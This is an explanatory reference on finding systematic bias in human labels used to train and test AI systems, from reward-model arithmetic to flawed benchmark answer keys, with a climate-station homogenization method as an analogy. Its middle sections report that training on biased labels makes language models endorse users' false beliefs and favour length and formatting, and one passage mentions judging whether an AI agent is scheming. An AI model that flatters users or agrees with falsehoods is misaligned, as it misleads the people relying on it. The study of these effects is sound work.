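# Detecting systematic bias in human labels used as ground truth for alignment

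## Human labels as measurements with no true value to check against

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to continue text. Its developers then train it further to answer as people want, and much of this training relies on people who read the model's answers and say which are better. People also supply the scores and answer keys that developers use to check whether the finished system is accurate or safe. These judgements are called labels, and the people who give them are called annotators. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, depends on labels for both training and testing.

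A *preference label* records which of two AI responses a person judged better. An *evaluation label* is a human score, verdict or answer key that developers use to grade an AI system's output. Developers usually use preference labels to fit a *reward model*, a second model that can score any response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model until its responses get high scores. Errors in the labels can therefore pass into the reward model and then into the language model.

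The standard reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score $r$ and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Suppose 100 annotators compare a long response with a short one and 60 choose the long one. The best fit sets the probability at 0.60, which requires a gap of $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$. Scores of 0.41 and 0 fit as well as 10.41 and 10, because the formula uses only the difference. If the two responses were equally good and the long one got its extra votes because annotators tend to favour length, the fitted gap would still be 0.41, since the formula has no term for why a response was chosen. The reward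 model also scores responses that nobody labelled, so this bias can affect many responses beyond this pair.

Developers treat labels as *ground truth* when they assume the labels are correct and measure everything else against them. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, note that the term has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it can mean a direct measurement at ground level rather than an interpretation of data gathered from afar. In machine learning, the term also covers labels much further removed from direct measurement. One popular dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on a field guide. Its poisonous class includes mushrooms of unknown edibility, and no record survives of which ones they were. A program that classifies one of these as edible is marked wrong, even if the mushroom is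 safe to eat.

AI systems that grade other AI systems are now also checked against human labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual check, which is to collect several human ratings per item, merge them into one, and count how often the AI judge gives the same answer. A judge that reproduces the raters' bias therefore scores better than one without it.

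### Random error and systematic bias

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that labelling is a form of measurement and deserves the same scrutiny as other measurements. A team defines a concept such as helpfulness, builds an instrument to measure it (instructions, an interface and a group of annotators), applies the instrument, and should then assess how good the measurements are.

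Metrology, the science of measurement, divides measurement error into two parts. The JCGM, the international committee that writes the field's standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Random error varies unpredictably and is generally assumed to average zero over many repetitions. For labels, *systematic bias* means error that leans in one direction, so averaging more labels does not shrink it.

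The arithmetic is short. Let a response deserve a true score $t$, and let each annotator's score be

$$y_i = t + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is the systematic bias and $e_i$ is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ labels gives $t + b + \bar{e}$. If the random errors are independent of one another, $\bar{e}$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Nothing happens to $b$. Take a five-point scale with $t = 3.0$, $b = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1.0$:

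| Labels averaged | Random error of the average | Systematic bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last column is $\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 costs a hundred times as much and removes almost none of the remaining error. It also makes the result look more accurate than it is, because the usual 95% confidence interval with 10,000 labels is narrow, from about 3.28 to 3.32, but doesn't contain the right answer.

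The JCGM vocabulary defines random error relative to the average of infinitely many repetitions, which anyone can approximate by collecting more labels. It defines systematic error relative to a true value, a trusted standard, or a value fixed by convention, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not provide any of these.

### Label sources and three patterns of bias

The cause of a bias usually affects a recognizable group of labels. A *label source* is any unit whose labels may share a cause of error: a person, a team, a contractor, a country office, an interface, or a version of the instructions. Each label belongs to several sources. In a commercial purchase of preference labels, as Lambert describes it, the buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions, and the vendor delivers weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with the first batches used for calibration. A label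 from week five therefore comes from a particular annotator, vendor, batch, screen layout and set of instructions, any of which could have biased it.

Bias can sit among sources in three ways. Suppose contractors A, B and C score similar batches of responses for eight weeks, and the responses deserve an average of 3.0 throughout. Leaving random error aside, their average scores would be:

| Pattern | Weeks 1–4 (A, B, C) | Weeks 5–8 (A, B, C) |
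|---|---|---|
| Constant lean in one source | 3.4, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.4, 3.0, 3.0 |
| Lean that begins at some date | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.4, 3.0, 3.0 |
| Lean shared by all sources | 3.4, 3.4, 3.4 | 3.4, 3.4, 3.4 |

A constant bias in A's scores appears as a gap between A and the others. The gap alone doesn't show who is wrong, since B and C could both be 0.4 too low. If the bias begins in week five, the evidence is better, because A's scores changed from their earlier level while the others' did not. If A had been the only contractor, the rise to 3.4 could just as well have meant that the responses had improved.

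*Source-specific bias* affects one source or a minority of them, while *shared bias* affects them all. Shared bias can't be detected from the table, because three unbiased contractors scoring responses that deserved 3.4 would produce exactly the same numbers. Shared bias can also begin on a particular date, for instance when every contractor receives the same new instructions, and then it looks like a change in the responses.

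Pooling labels from several contractors dilutes a bias specific to one of them. If contractor A supplies a third of the labels and has a bias of 0.4, it shifts the pooled average by about 0.13. The dilution depends on A's share of the labels, not their total number, so ordering more labels in the same proportions doesn't reduce that shift.

### Why agreement does not prove correctness

The most common quality check on labels is to give the same item to several annotators and see whether they agree. It is popular largely because it needs no true answer. It measures reliability, meaning whether a measurement can be repeated, but not validity, meaning whether the measurement is correct. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree while they all misread the concept, share a flawed assumption or follow an unclear instruction in the same way.

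Annotators can agree often and still be wrong. Suppose each pair of responses contains one that is accurate and one that is wrong but flattering, and each annotator independently picks the flattering one 90% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 82% of pairs ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), and nearly all of that agreement is on the wrong response. Taking a majority vote among three annotators makes the labels worse, because the majority picks the wrong response 97% of the time. On a harder task where each annotator is right 70% of the time, two annotators agree on only 58% of pairs, but a majority of three is right 78% of the time, so choosing between the two sets of labels by agreement would select the less accurate one.

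Several of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed acknowledged that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels, but project managers felt they had to reach it anyway for outsiders to accept their data. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because it may come from careless annotators, vague instructions, items that lack the information needed to judge them, or real differences in values.

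### Why there is often no gold standard

Teams often try to check annotators against answers known to be right, using *gold labels*, which are usually expert judgements on a subset of the items. This can work well for photographs of plants, but it often fails for the judgements that matter in alignment.

Sometimes no right answer exists. Lambert stresses that the preferred response in a pair is only better than the alternative, and both may be correct or both wrong. Labels can still be biased in such cases, because a buyer of labels normally asks for something in particular. If the instructions ask for the clearer response and one contractor's annotators keep choosing the longer one, their labels differ systematically from what the buyer asked for, even though there is no fact about which response is truly preferable. Judging labels against the instructions is close to the JCGM's option of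 a reference fixed by convention. Some errors are also obvious without any reference. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a photo of a tree labelled as a strawberry, which is wrong whatever species the tree is.

Experts may also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The team measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters match perfectly, and classed values below 0.40 as poor. The values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 and were lowest for boundaries, meaning how clear the AI was about its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on that scale, including 163 of the 170 that a more lenient colleague rated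 4.

The interviews pointed to a difference in standards behind scores that, on their own, look like a large, constant bias in one rater. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only when the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response made no claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that both positions are clinically defensible and that averaging them yields a standard neither psychiatrist holds. If the scoring guide had specified whether an explicit reminder was required, much of the gap would probably have closed, but only by siding with one of them. Three raters are too few to show how common such splits are, but they do show that the gold standard may depend on which expert is asked.

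In other cases, the task is too hard for the person checking it. Högberg and colleagues note that it is awkward to use human answers to train and grade a system meant to surpass human ability. Researchers on scalable oversight (supervising work too difficult for a person to judge directly) usually propose splitting the work into smaller questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that some of these questions will still be matters of judgement on which experts differ, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming (pursuing hidden aims against its overseers). It is an open question whether the smaller questions are reliably easier to judge than the whole.

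*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution to the lack of known correct answers for multiple-choice questions that span several specialities. Each specialist says only whether the option from their own field fits. Specialists who cannot identify the right answer can often still rule out a wrong one, and enough of these exclusions yield an unbiased estimate of an AI system's accuracy. The method needs a fixed list of answer options, which comparisons between two essays or two safety arguments lack.

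### Comparing neighbours

Climate scientists have a similar problem with old temperature records, since nobody can go back and measure what the temperature really was. They get around it by comparing each weather station with its *neighbours*, stations close enough to experience nearly the same weather. Subtract one record from the other and the weather largely cancels, so a lasting jump in what remains points to a change at one of the stations, such as a move or a new thermometer. The same subtraction works on labels. Write $c$ for the bias that all sources share and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the source-specific biases of two contractors who score nearly the same material. Apart from random error, the difference between their averages is

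$$(t + c + b_1) - (t + c + b_2) = b_1 - b_2$$

The true score $t$ and the shared bias $c$ both drop out, so comparisons of this kind don't require knowing $t$, but they can't detect $c$.

Comparing sources that label comparable material can show that one of them has shifted, roughly when, and by how much. The rest of this reference explains what this requires in practice and compares it with *annotator models*, which estimate each annotator's errors and the hidden true labels together. It also identifies which biases both methods miss and how much an *anchor*, outside information such as a small trusted sample, can help with those.

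## Systematic biases that have been found in preference and evaluation labels

Evidence of bias in labels comes from two kinds of study. Some researchers count how often annotators in an existing dataset chose the response with a particular *attribute*, a property visible in the text, such as length or a numbered list. A preference found this way may reflect quality rather than bias, because responses with lists, for example, may also be better organized. Other researchers run experiments in which they change the attribute or the labelling conditions and keep everything else as similar as they can. Experiments separate bias from quality more reliably, but they are smaller and use more artificial material.

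### Length, formatting and tone

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the preferred and rejected responses in several preference datasets. In LMSYS-Arena, people put questions to two AI models and voted for the better answer. In AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, OpenAI's model GPT-4 supplied the labels. Each cell gives the preferred responses first and the rejected ones second:

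| Dataset | Labeller | Average words | Contain bold text | Contain a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena (49,865 pairs) | People | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval (169,927 pairs) | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback (61,135 pairs) | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% |

Preferred responses were longer in all three datasets, by about 20% where people voted and 36% in AlpacaEval. The gap in bold text between preferred and rejected responses was 3 percentage points for people and 26 for GPT-4 in AlpacaEval. These gaps depend on the responses in each dataset as well as on the labellers. For example, bold text is much rarer in LMSYS-Arena, so people had fewer chances to favour it.

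The instructions given to labellers may also affect bias. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the response with the higher average score won. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why format bias was weaker in UltraFeedback than in datasets that asked for one overall judgement.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how five attributes affect people's preferences between responses: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each attribute, an AI model rewrote responses to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that attribute. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute, and the majority choice was used.

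On average, people slightly disfavoured the added attribute, with a correlation of −0.12 between having more of it and winning the vote. For a reward model judging the same pairs, the correlation was +0.36. The model's training data may explain part of the difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from that data, treating the labels as human choices. When only one response had a list, that response won 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one had jargon.

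In the controlled pairs, people showed a weaker preference for jargon and a stronger preference for lists than in the training data. Some of the apparent preference for jargon therefore probably came from other qualities of the responses that contained it, while the preference for lists looks real. These differences could also have arisen because people noticed an attribute more easily when little else varied. The experiment could miss a modest preference, because with 100 pairs a vote share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

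An answer's tone can bias annotators' judgements of its factual accuracy as well as their preferences. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2024) varied the assertiveness of AI-written answers and found that this changed the rate of factual errors annotators perceived in them. Asking annotators to count errors instead of choosing the answer they like therefore does not remove this kind of bias.

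### Agreement with the user

Evidence on whether people favour sycophantic responses is mixed. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. The questions expressed opinions on matters such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so agreeing with the user was not necessarily a mistake.

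In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia study a more serious case, in which the user holds a false belief and a response either endorses or corrects it. They cite an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that human labellers favoured responses matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness.

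Their measure of annotator bias uses only mixed pairs, where one response agrees with the false belief ($y_1$) and the other corrects it ($y_0$). For a given prompt $x$, it averages the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1)}\right]$$

The average gives more weight to responses the language model is more likely to produce. A positive $B$ means the labels tend to favor agreement. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a pair's log-odds equal its score gap, $B$ is how much higher, on average, the reward model scores agreeing responses than correcting ones.

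If annotators pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in every mixed pair, $B$ is about 0.41. However, agreeing responses can win most comparisons even when $B$ is negative. Suppose the model has one agreeing response and ten equally likely corrections. Annotators pick the agreeing response 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually good. The agreeing response wins 54% of all comparisons, yet $B$ is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

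Estimating $B$ requires repeated labels or a fitted model, because a pair with a single label has an observed win rate of 0 or 1, which gives infinite log-odds.

### How training amplifies a bias

Training on a reward model usually penalizes the language model for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with a false belief rises exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. When $\beta$ is small, comparing the average scores is enough, so agreement rises if $B$ is positive and the labels fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

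Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.41 higher than every correction. Annotators who choose agreement 60% of the time produce this gap.

| Optimization strength $\beta$ | Responses that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

A model trained on labels from annotators who moderately favor agreement with the user can thus end up agreeing almost always. The effect nearly disappears if the starting model almost always corrects the user, because training has few agreeing responses to promote. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase agreement even if agreeing responses score lower on average, so the sign of $B$ no longer determines the direction of the change.

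Shapira and colleagues tested how reward model scores affect a language model's behaviour. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average and fell on the others. The experiment did not measure annotators' choices, so the link from labels to scores rests on the theory.

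Zhang and colleagues tested how biased labels affect a reward model by planting a formatting bias. They removed all examples with lists from a training set, then added pairs in which the response with a list always won, making up 0.7% of the data. On test pairs that differed only in whether they had a list, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs that favored bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Language models trained with the biased reward models then used more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger when new responses from the changing model were collected and scored throughout training.

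These few pairs had such a large effect partly because the rest of the data had no lists to offset them. Pooling labels from many contractors dilutes one contractor's bias about an attribute only if the others also label responses with that attribute. For example, if a single contractor labels all the responses with tables, its bias for or against tables may pass into the reward model undiluted, even if it supplies only a small share of the labels.

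### The labelling interface and AI suggestions

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when an interface misreports their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Some gave reasons that applied only to the response they had rejected.

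The swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were biased. The page hid the other response, which made the swap harder to spot. But the result suggests that asking annotators to explain their labels is a poor way to catch recording errors. Wu gives an example of such an error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that was found only months after release, through manual inspection. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

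Wu also randomly swapped labels in a large set of human preferences and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on untouched test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss the problem. Swapping 30% raised the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29. Random label errors thus caused a systematic bias in the reward model, which relied more on length as the labels became less informative.

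Screen layout can change the labels annotators give. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes an experiment in which annotators judged whether statements were hateful or offensive. The labels differed significantly depending on whether the task appeared on one screen or was split across two. They also differed with the annotator's first language. If a developer changes the layout between batches, the labels could therefore shift on that date even if the material stays the same.

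AI tools may also bias labels. In a separate experiment, Beck asked annotators to check suggested labels that they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a suggestion when they had to supply the right value as well as report the error, so that design would leave more of the AI's errors in the labels. Annotators who were more sceptical of AI checked the suggestions more accurately.

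This experiment concerns suggestions built into the task and doesn't measure how labels change when annotators consult a chatbot on their own. If annotators at several contractors consulted the same chatbot, its biases could enter the labels from all of those contractors.

### Changes over time

Annotators' judgments can also shift as they work. Beck found that people became less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on, though the effect was small. If everyone sees the statements in the same order, the later ones get slightly more lenient labels. Giving each annotator a different random order spreads the leniency evenly across statements, but if the early labels were right, the overall average is still too lenient.

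*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 people each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as cat or truck. The correct categories are known, so the paper compared each person's accuracy on the first and second hundred photographs. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nine of them had passed the attention checks meant to catch careless annotators.

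One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much less accurate. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for a stretch in the middle of the session and then recovered. Other annotators stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs don't explain the drops. Chance doesn't explain most of them either, because if everyone had been 95% accurate throughout, about one person in 2,571 would have shown such a large drop.

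These cases involve only 0.7% of annotators. They concern accuracy and don't show that anyone began to favour a particular category, so they are weaker evidence of systematic bias than the growing leniency that Beck found. But they show that attention checks can miss a large change in one person's work. Detecting a similar change in preference labels would require comparing the person's labels with other annotators' labels or with their own earlier ones.

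Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain could change what annotators reward over time, perhaps making them favour emotionally validating responses. Averaging labels would not remove such a shift, as with any systematic bias. The paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but no measurements, and whether strain has any such effect is unknown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain in this workforce comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that little of it concerns preference labels.

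### Wrong answer keys

An answer key is a set of evaluation labels that developers reuse, so a mistake in it affects every run of the test. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that gets every question right scores 90%, and a system that makes the same mistakes as the key can score higher.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions supplied by the experts who contributed the problems. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to fail several problems, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions to all but one of these. The agent's answers matched the corrected solutions, so its final score was 49 out of 50. The team also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and changed the answer key to accept the different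 choices it had seen.

The same problem affects Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a widely used test of expert-level academic questions. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), physicists reviewed 98 HLE physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of these failures to a flawed question or answer key, 4 to the automatic grader and 8 to the model. Across six physics tests, they attributed 194 of 308 error cases to flawed questions or keys, 95 to graders and 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity.

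After the team removed the flawed HLE questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing questions that a model has failed almost always raises its score, so the evidence that the questions were flawed is the physicists' judgement, not the higher score. The review also left out questions where the model's answer matched an incorrect answer key. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter theory problems, is stronger because physicists reviewed every problem regardless of how the model had answered. They repaired 29 and removed one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

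Other reviews of HLE also found many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions examined closely. It excludes other questions because more than one answer was defensible. The answer key for a question on metal fatigue used a limit of 10 million loading cycles, although 1 million is equally standard. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the research organization FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

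Findings like these prompted revised versions of the exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes one in which reviewers checked the question, the answer and the written explanation separately. Among the items that failed the first round, faults were more common in the answers and explanations than in the questions.

AI systems can help find errors in answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and rechecked by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered "correctly". This revealed two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, and none in the keys to two other exams. The check misses an error when several models make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. It also tends to raise scores, because nobody rechecks the questions on which the models and the key agree.

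### Which biases are source-specific and which are shared

Few of these studies were designed to compare label sources, so deciding which of the biases they found are source-specific takes some inference. The effect of screen layout is source-specific if only some annotators use a given layout. The sharp falls in accuracy in CIFAR-10H are also source-specific, since other people labelled the same photographs correctly. Comparing sources can reveal both effects, although the layout experiment doesn't show which layout gives better labels.

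People and GPT-4 seem to at least partly share a preference for length. Longer responses won in all three datasets in the table, whether people or GPT-4 supplied the labels. Comparing human and GPT-4 labels on the same pairs would reveal only the difference between their biases. Annotators may also share a bias toward assertive language, since no study here identifies a group free of it.

Most annotators may grow more lenient during a task. If they see the items in different orders, researchers can still detect this by comparing the labels that the same items received early and late in a session.

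Whether independent annotators can reveal a bias towards agreeing with the user depends on its cause. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour responses that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when people label responses to prompts they wrote themselves, and comparing their labels with independent annotators' labels for the same pairs would show a difference. If annotators instead favour whatever seems kind to the user, both groups would have the bias and their labels could agree.

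Answer keys are harder to classify because a test usually has only one. There is nothing to compare a wrong key with until someone else works through the questions, as AI systems and outside experts did in the corrections above.

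## How climate scientists find faulty weather stations by comparing neighbours

Long temperature records contain shifts not caused by the climate. These can appear when observers move a station from a town to a cooler airport, an agency replaces glass thermometers with electronic ones, or buildings go up around the site. Such a change can alter the readings by as much as the climate changed over the twentieth century. A *break* is a date when the average of a series shifts and stays shifted. *Homogenization* means finding and removing the breaks that the climate did not cause.

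Written station histories would settle many cases, but most are missing or incomplete. Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2024), in *An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880*, used a global archive of 27,868 stations. Only about 10,000 had any recorded change of site or equipment, and more than 99% of those were in the United States or islands affiliated with it. More than 90% of the breaks they detected matched no recorded move or change of instrument. Some of these may be false alarms, but many stations have no history to match. Climate scientists therefore need a method that works from the readings alone. A developer who buys labels is in a similar position if a contractor retrains its annotators without telling anyone.

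The most widely used method comes from Menne and Williams (2009), *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*. NOAA, the US weather and climate agency, applies it to the station archive that supplies the land readings for its global temperature dataset.

### Why subtracting a neighbour exposes a fault

Subtracting the monthly readings of a nearby station $Y$ from those of station $X$ cancels the regional weather, just as subtracting one contractor's scores from another's cancels the true score. The remaining differences come from the two sites and their equipment, plus small local variations. These differences, in order of time, form a *difference series*. If someone moves station $X$ to a spot 0.5 °C warmer, the difference series rises by 0.5 °C and stays there.

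Subtraction also makes small shifts easier to see. If both stations' readings have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their correlation is $r$, the difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With $\sigma = 1.5$ °C and $r = 0.95$, that is 0.47 °C. The 0.5 °C shift is a third of the standard deviation of the station's monthly readings, but slightly more than that of the difference series. The gain shrinks as the correlation falls. At $r = 0.5$ the difference varies as much as the original readings, and below that subtraction adds noise. In the US volunteer network that Menne and Williams studied, 90% of the correlations between stations and their 100 nearest neighbours were 0.8 or higher.

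### From difference series to a corrected record

The algorithm has six steps, and it treats every station in turn as the *target*, the station under test.

**1. Choose neighbours and subtract.** The algorithm takes the 100 nearest stations and ranks them by how well their month-to-month temperature changes correlate with the target station's. It uses changes because a break, or sudden shift in a station's readings, distorts them much less than the temperatures themselves. If a station reads 1 °C too warm from June 1950 onwards, every temperature from then on is wrong, but the only wrong change is the one from May to June 1950. The algorithm starts with the 40 best-correlated neighbours and swaps in others where records are thin, so that at least seven have data in every month if possible. It then removes the normal seasonal cycle from each station's record and subtracts each neighbour's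 record from the target's.

**2. Look for shifts.** Each difference series goes through the standard normal homogeneity test, which the climatologist Hans Alexandersson published in 1986. The test first rescales the series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each possible break date $y$ in a series of $n$ months, let $\bar z_1$ be the average up to $y$ and $\bar z_2$ the average after it. The test statistic is

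$$T_0 = \max_{1 \le y < n}\left[\,y\,\bar z_1^{\,2} + (n-y)\,\bar z_2^{\,2}\,\right]$$

Without a break, both averages stay near zero wherever the series is cut. A break pushes them in opposite directions, and squaring stops them from cancelling. For example, suppose 120 months of differences have random variation of 0.5 °C and a 0.5 °C step after month 60. After rescaling, the two halves average about −0.45 and +0.45, so cutting at month 60 gives $60 \times 0.2 + 60 \times 0.2 = 24$. Cutting at month 30 gives only 8, because the second part then mixes months from before and after the step. A series of this length with no break produces a value above roughly 9 about 5% of the time, so 24 is strong evidence of a break.

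The test finds one break at a time, but a long record may contain several. The algorithm therefore splits the series at the detected date and tests each part again, until no part has a break that exceeds the threshold. Between rounds of splitting, it rejoins adjacent segments and repeats the test, because a break that exceeded the threshold early on may no longer do so once the algorithm has found others around it.

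**3. Check the shape.** A slow drift can also exceed the threshold. If trees gradually shade a station, its readings early and late in the record have different averages even though nothing happened on any particular date. The algorithm therefore fits five shapes to the data around each suspected break:

| Shape of the difference series | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 |
| Steady slope | 2 |
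| Step between two flat levels | 3 |
| Step within a steady slope | 4 |
| Step where the slope also changes | 5 |

More flexible shapes always fit at least as well, so the algorithm charges for each extra parameter. It picks the shape with the lowest Bayesian information criterion,

$$\mathrm{BIC} = n'\ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SSE}}{n'}\right) + p\,\ln n'$$

where $n'$ is the number of months, $p$ the number of parameters and SSE the sum of squared differences between the fitted line and the data. With 100 months, each parameter adds 4.6 to the score. A step has two more parameters than a flat line, so it wins only if it reduces the squared error by about 9% or more. If a steady slope scores best, the algorithm discards the suspected break.

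**4. Find the station responsible.** A break in $X - Y$ could come from either station. The algorithm provisionally counts it against both, then adds up the counts for each station and date. It assigns the break to the station with the highest count and subtracts one from the count of each neighbour whose comparison with that station showed the break. It repeats this until no count exceeds one. Suppose five stations are all neighbours of one another and some of them shift by the same amount in the same month:

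| Stations that shift | Pairs showing a break | Counts for A, B, C, D, E | Break assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AB, AC, AD, AE | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | A |
| A and B | AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | A and B |
| A, B and C | AD, AE, BD, BE, CD, CE | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | D and E |

In the second row, assigning the break to A lowers the counts of C, D and E to one, which leaves B as the only other candidate. In the last row, the algorithm picks the two stations where nothing happened. Counting identifies the stations whose readings shifted relative to most of their neighbours, and these are the faulty ones only if faulty stations are a minority at that date. Similarly, if three of five contractors adopted the same mistaken reading of an instruction in the same week, the algorithm would pick the two who hadn't changed.

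About two-thirds of the stations in the US volunteer network switched from glass to electronic thermometers in the mid- and late 1980s, but the switch took several years, so most of a station's neighbours usually did not change in the same month. Menne and Williams note that the method fails if every station changes on exactly the same date, which is the climate equivalent of a bias shared by all labellers.

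**5. Settle the date.** Because of random variation, comparisons with different neighbours can give slightly different dates for the same shift, especially when the shift is small. Menne and Williams used simulations to estimate how far the detected date typically falls from the true one for a shift of a given size. The algorithm merges detected dates that fall within that range of one another. It uses the date of a recorded event at the station if one falls within the range, and otherwise the most common detected date.

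**6. Estimate the size and correct the record.** Each neighbour with no break of its own for at least 24 months on either side of the shift gives an estimate of its size. The algorithm needs at least three estimates and takes the median, so one bad neighbour has little influence. It corrects the record only if the estimates are consistent. For an upward shift, it multiplies the distance between the median and the first quartile (the value that a quarter of the estimates fall below) by 2.5 and subtracts this from the median. The result must be above zero. If the median is 0.5 °C and the first quartile is 0.4 °C, the result is 0.25 °C, and the algorithm makes the correction. If the first quartile is 0.2 °C, the result is −0.25 °C, and it does not. Corrections adjust earlier readings to match the station's most recent level. This is a convention and does not imply that the latest readings are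 the accurate ones.

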